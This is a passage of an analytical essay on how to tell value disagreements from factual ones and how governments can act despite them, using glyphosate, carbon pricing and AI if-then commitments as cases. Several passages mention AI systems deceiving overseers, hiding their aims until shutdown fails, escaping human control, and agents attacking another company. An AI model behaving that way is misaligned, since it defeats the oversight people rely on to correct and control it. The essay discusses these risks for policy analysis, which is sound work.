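Someone who accepts the objection can still benefit from learning that a disagreement is irreducible, because research money can then go elsewhere and the parties can look for another way to decide. Suppose P and Q agree that the risk of a catastrophe is 5%. P counts only the harm to people alive today, which is 100 units, while Q includes future generations and counts 1,000. A safeguard that removes the risk costs 10 units. Without it, P expects to lose 5 units and Q expects to lose 50, so only Q would buy it.

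Another study of the risk would change P's or Q's choice only if it moved the estimate below 1%, where Q would stop buying, or above 10%, where P would start. Their values are irreducibly different, but the difference affects the decision only when the estimate is between those two figures. Before giving up on research, P and Q should therefore ask how likely it is to move the estimate outside that range.

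If P and Q probably won't resolve their disagreement, they can bargain. P would pay up to 5 for the safeguard and Q up to 50, so if P pays 3 and Q pays 7, each pays less than the safeguard is worth to them, and neither has to change their mind about future generations. If they can't divide the cost, they could hedge by choosing a cheaper measure that both find worthwhile, such as keeping the ability to shut a system down later. A vote would also produce a decision, but it would ignore how strongly each side cares.

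These methods themselves need some common ground. People in a disagreement as deep as Fogelin's may not accept the same voting rule, and future generations, whom Q cares about most, can't take part in the bargain. Calling a disagreement irreducible can also make it worse. Koçak and colleagues cite an experiment by Guilbeault and others in which people became less open to opposing arguments after learning that the person making those arguments thought differently than they did. Koçak and colleagues suspect the participants began to see the other person as a member of a rival group.

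The most serious failure is mislabeling the disagreement. If a model records P and Q's dispute as one about "expected harm" when they actually disagree about whose interests count, a funder may pay for better estimates of harm. Those studies won't change either position, and whichever side benefits from delay can keep asking for more. Whoever picks the number for the official model also settles a moral question without any vote or bargain, and most people affected by it won't know.

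The opposite mistake is to treat a dispute that evidence could settle as one about values, which ends research too early. Koçak and colleagues classed one dispute about whether probability estimates are valid as "evaluative". But researchers can learn something about that from forecasters' records, so a funder who took the label to mean there was nothing to study would be wrong. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how people could tell that they have reached the point where Fogelin would have them stop reasoning. They often can't. An unnecessary study wastes money, but people who wrongly decide that their dispute is about values may never look for the evidence that would have ended it.

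P and Q can at least test the label before relying on it by each writing down what they would choose if the risk were 0.5%, 5% or 15%. If their choices differ only at 5%, their values differ in a way that matters over a known range. If P would refuse the safeguard even at 15%, the 100 units and the cost of 10 don't describe what P cares about, and P and Q have not yet identified what they disagree about.

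## Naming disagreements when governments must agree on action

P and Q could compare what they would choose at different levels of risk because neither had a reason to lie, but governments often do. Suppose P and Q are governments sharing the cost of the same safeguard, which costs 10 units and is worth 5 to P and 50 to Q. If Q admits how much it values the safeguard, P can offer 1 unit and wait, because Q would rather pay the other 9 than go without. Q therefore does better by understating its worry. A government may also want a particular answer to a factual question, since the answer could determine whether its AI companies have to stop work.

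### Choosing an input to reach a conclusion

Suppose a country's law forbids releasing an AI system if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, and officials calculate the risk with the three-step model. They use 0.8 and 0.5 for the first two steps, so the total stays below 1% as long as step 3 is below 0.025. Estimates of step 3 run from B's 0.003 to A's 0.5. A ministry that wants the release can choose 0.02 and report a risk of 0.8%, while one that wants to block it can choose 0.03 and report 1.2%. Both values for step 3 are well within the range of expert opinion, so neither ministry has to misstate anything.

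American governments have made choices like this about the social cost of carbon, a dollar figure for the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Officials use it to judge whether climate rules are worth their cost. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the federal estimate was about seven times lower than the previous one. The first Trump administration had kept the same computer models but counted only harm within the United States. It also lowered the figure further by adding a higher discount rate, the quantity Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about.

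People can sincerely believe that a government should count only harm to its own country, so the change doesn't prove that anyone worked backwards from a conclusion. But because the models were the same, outsiders could see which inputs had changed and how much each one mattered. The shared method didn't stop the administration from making the change, but it gave opponents something specific to attack. In 2020 a federal court in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because officials had ignored harm abroad. Making a choice visible may have no consequences if no court or parliament can act on it.

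A government can also influence a result through choices that don't appear as numbers in the model, such as which studies to admit and what to assess. A long dispute about a weedkiller centred on these choices.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In 2015, a group of 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

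In a fact sheet, EFSA (2015) said that it had assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC had also considered the products that farmers spray, which contain other ingredients. EFSA thought this distinction "mainly explains" why the two bodies weighed the data differently. People often explain the difference by saying that IARC judges *hazard*, whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators judge *risk*, whether it will do so at the doses people encounter. The two bodies do have these different roles, but this can't be the whole explanation, because EFSA's 2015 conclusion was also about hazard.

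Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) gave a longer account in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for EFSA and for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which had drafted the European assessment, so theirs is one side's version. They point to differences in which studies each body accepted. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so it knew the manufacturers' animal studies through summaries that other agencies had published. The European assessors had the full reports and counted five valid studies of rats and mice that IARC hadn't used.

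The two bodies also interpreted some of the same data differently. In one study both used, researchers fed male mice glyphosate for two years and looked for haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels.

| Daily dose, in mg per kg of body weight | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with the cancer, out of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A *pairwise* test compares the highest dose with no dose. If four cancers were spread by chance among those 100 mice, all four would fall in the high-dose group about one time in 17, which just misses the usual standard of one in 20. A *trend* test uses all 200 mice to check whether cancers become more common as the dose rises. By chance, all four cancers would fall in the high-dose group only about one time in 280.

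IARC's experts relied on the trend, while the European assessors gave more weight to the pairwise result. The European assessors also noted that 8% was within the range the laboratory had seen in untreated mice, and that similar doses in other studies had not produced the increase.

By then, 94 scientists, including Portier and Armstrong, had rejected the European reasoning in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016). They argued that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, and that most of the untreated mice used for comparison were of the wrong strain or from the wrong period. They also denied that the extra studies cleared glyphosate. Two of the extra mouse studies showed a rising trend in kidney tumours and two in lymphoma, although the European assessors had set one of the kidney studies aside because its mice probably had a virus. Because the full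 reports were confidential, outsiders could not check how the assessors had read them.

So the two sides disagreed about why they disagreed. Someone who accepted EFSA's explanation would pay for tests of the other ingredients, while someone who accepted the critics' explanation would ask the companies to publish their studies and try to settle how to weigh a trend. Each explanation also suited the people who offered it, since EFSA's implied that neither body had made a mistake and the critics' implied that the European assessment was wrong.

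Each body's record on other substances gives some evidence about whether it tends to favour one side. Tarazona and colleagues found equivalent verdicts for about half of the 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed. The European Union was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11. This record suggests that the EU regulator doesn't always favour industry, though eight of the 11 cases where IARC was stricter came from its recent reports, so the pattern may have been changing.

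### What happened after the diagnosis

Naming the difference had one fairly quick result. EFSA proposed that national authorities examine the toxicity of each product, and in 2016 the European Commission banned the surfactant POE-tallowamine from products containing glyphosate. Neither IARC nor EFSA had to change its conclusion about glyphosate itself.

The main dispute continued. The European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate until December 2033. According to EFSA's website, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judged the hazard separately in the review that preceded the renewal. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published an experiment on 1,020 rats that tested both pure glyphosate and two commercial products, so it addressed the question about ingredients directly. The lowest dose was the European Union's acceptable daily intake. The researchers reported increases in several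 kinds of tumour.

G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei* reports that the BfR replied that some tumours showed no clear relation to dose, and asked for the raw data and a closer look at the historical controls. These were much the same issues as ten years earlier. Bailee Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that ECHA's committee decided on 8 September 2026 that the study didn't change its view. EFSA then had six months to say whether the study changed its assessment of the risk.

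American regulators have also turned to the questions that the dispute identified. In August 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of the studies it had found and asked the public whether it was complete, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026). This lets people challenge the choice of evidence before they know the verdict, when they have less opportunity to pick studies for their results. In September the EPA and the health department agreed to coordinate research on subjects including whole products and their surfactants, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). EFSA had pointed to both 11 years earlier.

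People who commission research may still prefer one answer. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had argued for years that glyphosate was dangerous, and his department put a lot of money into studying it. When one of its institutes published three documents in November 2026, his allies said the documents contained new data that would force the government to act. In the blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, Health Nerd (2026), a critic of Kennedy, found no new data in them.

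The courts haven't settled whether glyphosate causes cancer either. Bayer, which sells it, won a US Supreme Court case in June 2026, but Maurin's *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* (2026) notes that the case concerned who had authority over the matter, not the cancer question. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

The case is modest evidence that naming cruxes helps. Naming them led to a ban on one ingredient and to better-targeted research, but the research came slowly, and the parties could still dispute each new result on the same grounds as before.

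### Leaving the crux unnamed

Governments may do better not to ask why they disagree. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorized agreements* to explain how judges with different philosophies decide cases together. People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because she thinks humans owe it something, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law, but it could fail if they had to agree on their reasons first.

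Sunstein thought silence about principles saves time and lets people who lose one case keep their deepest beliefs out of the argument. It also makes views easier to change. A government that has publicly based its policy on a risk estimate of 0.1% may be embarrassed to raise it to 5%, while one that has only agreed to inspections can change its estimate quietly.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, proposing that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about long-term risks cooperate on selected policies that both groups want, while keeping their separate reasons. Bristow and colleagues add a reason not to dwell on the difference, which is that when people sort themselves into opposed groups, they stereotype one another more easily and fewer people remain who can explain each group to the other. Bristow and colleagues also think that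 many of the two camps' other disputes come from their different estimates of the risk from uncontrollable AI, so researchers who leave that crux unnamed may keep arguing about its consequences.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) records a real agreement of roughly this kind between two groups with opposite outlooks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, from *AI 2027*, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan, from *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

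They nevertheless agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test leading systems, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They wanted governments to have enough technical staff to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that nobody should let current AI systems control critical infrastructure such as nuclear weapons.

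Companies are trying to automate their own research. *AI 2027* predicts that this will cause an explosion in AI abilities, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect shortages of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent one. All five writers still want governments to watch for a secret explosion, because it would be dangerous if it happened.

The agreement differs from Sunstein's model because its authors state their differences openly. For example, they all support research on alignment, but their text in the magazine Asterisk explains that Kapoor and Narayanan think much of the control over AI can come from other methods, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those methods to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Naming a disagreement evidently doesn't have to prevent agreement on measures, at least among people who aren't negotiating for a country.

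Most of the agreed measures also require little sacrifice compared with stopping development. The five authors would probably disagree again over a restriction that required a large one, because its value depends on the probability they dispute. They will not soon learn from events who is right. Several of the people involved had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They planned to develop measurements that would show earlier which future was coming.

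Parties can also agree on a goal without deciding what measures to take. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security order stable enough to build it. Almost any government could accept this. But a government that wants to restrict AI chips and one that wants to sell them could both claim to be pursuing this goal, so the disagreement would return as soon as they had to act.

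### If-then commitments

Another approach is to name the crux and decide in advance what to do about each answer. Karnofsky (2024) calls this an *if-then commitment*. If an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and developers will delay the model if necessary to put them in place. Resolving the crux then helps the parties decide what to do, because they have already said which answer would change their actions.

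The main example in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who think such an AI is close would expect the commitment to require strong protections soon, while people who think it is decades away would expect it to require little more than testing.

Suppose the tests cost 0.1 units and the protections cost 10. A government that thinks the capability has a 2% chance of appearing expects to pay 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. One that thinks the chance is 60% expects to pay 6.1. Both can sign, as long as each believes the protections would be worth their cost once the capability existed. The commitment also partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies based on contested probabilities, because a restriction would depend on a test result rather than a forecast.

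An if-then commitment can bypass a disagreement about whether something will happen, but not one about what it would mean. For example, even if testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael, the median pair for the METR question, would put the risk at 0.22% and 30.5% respectively. With 100 units of harm at stake, Yael would give up 10 units for a safeguard and Blake wouldn't. Weapons are an easier case, because people who disagree about AI takeover can still agree that a novice shouldn't have an expert adviser on nerve gas.

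The parties first need a trigger they would all recognise. Karnofsky suggests an AI that gives a college-educated person with no relevant expertise a more than 10% chance of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. A government could try to change any of these thresholds.

Once governments agree on a capability that should trigger action, someone has to measure whether a model has it. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a weapon with and without the AI's help, but nobody can allow that. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, or test whether the AI answers questions as well as an expert. A poor score on an easy test is some reassurance, though the model may do better with different prompts or tools. A good score may only mean that the model memorised similar problems. Developers can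 allow for these errors by acting when a model comes near the trigger, before it has clearly crossed it.

The response must also be specific. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only if a determined person reliably fails to get the dangerous advice from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't release or even keep the model.

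*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would have states make such commitments to one another and verify each other's compliance. It leaves national AI safety institutes to decide when AI comes too close to escaping human control. One reader complained that this leaves the crucial details for later. Incentives are also a problem, because each institute belongs to a government with an interest in the result. According to the paper, states that signed would want to check on each other, but they can only check compliance with a trigger they have defined. If they postpone the definition, the treaty is itself an incompletely theorized agreement about the thing that matters most.

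People may also change their minds about what should count as a trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that someone writing a commitment in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly done it, and that companies should therefore pause. This is weak evidence that people in 2020 would have agreed, because anyone choosing triggers in hindsight can choose ones that events have already met. Writing triggers down early avoids this problem.

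### When the trigger becomes expensive

Writing a commitment down doesn't ensure that anyone will keep it. In 2024, Karnofsky could cite Anthropic's promise to pause deployment and development if necessary to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

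Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for cases where a rival outside the system was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new condition is much broader, since companies in a close race usually lack a significant lead. A promise to pause is easy to make while the trigger is far away. When the trigger is near, a company that pauses alone loses business and may not reduce the risk much, because its rivals carry on.

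OpenAI's case is less clear. Its original framework allowed further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and it began releasing the model two days later with limits on those capabilities. The release may not have broken the original rule, which took safeguards into account. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). But that pause followed an attack by its own agents on another company, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

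These cases are evidence against relying on voluntary commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment primer had already called insufficient in the long run. They provide less evidence about commitments that a regulator enforces. States would face the same temptation as companies, with no regulator above them, so under a treaty each state would need to be able to see whether the others had stopped. As with the social cost of carbon, having a written policy at least made Anthropic's change visible, because anyone could compare the old version with the new one.

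### Two ways of advising governments

Governments also need usable accounts of expert disagreement. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that advisers should resist pressure to give a single answer when knowledge is uncertain. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies often gave narrow ranges, but together they differed so much that they supported no clear ranking of the technologies. A minister who received only one of them would have overestimated how much experts knew.

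Stirling wanted advisers to give *plural and conditional* advice, presenting several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and stating the assumptions, questions or values on which each depends. On glyphosate, they might have told ministers that the case for calling it a probable carcinogen is stronger if one counts significant trends in individual studies and includes commercial products, but weaker if one looks at pure glyphosate and requires consistent results across studies. Ministers would then have had to say which approach they were taking and why.

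The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews the evidence for governments and records where experts disagree, including on how likely people are to lose control of AI. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe and recommends no particular policy. In its scenarios up to 2030, AI progress might slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up if AI begins to accelerate research.

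The report gives no single probability, which avoids false precision and lets governments with different interests accept it as a common starting point. A headline figure would probably have drawn most of the attention and given every government a number to attack. But saying that experts disagree doesn't tell ministers what each view would imply for policy, and it lets them follow whichever experts they prefer without defending those experts' assumptions.

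Conditional advice makes that harder, but it takes more work to produce. The report's writers would have to agree on which assumptions matter, and governments that dislike one of the resulting policies might refuse to support the report. The advice would also be longer, and officials who want to delay could use its many conditions as a reason to wait.

For the three-step example, plural and conditional advice could be short. If operators are likely to see small failures before a large one, B's 0.12% is reasonable, and the government should make companies report failures and keep the ability to shut systems down. If capable systems are likely to hide their aims until shutdown no longer works, A's 20% is reasonable, and the government should restrict such systems before deployment. A minister who chose the first policy would be publicly relying on the claim that warnings will come early. If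 an AI system then concealed a serious failure from its operators, parliament would have a reason to ask whether the minister still believed that claim.
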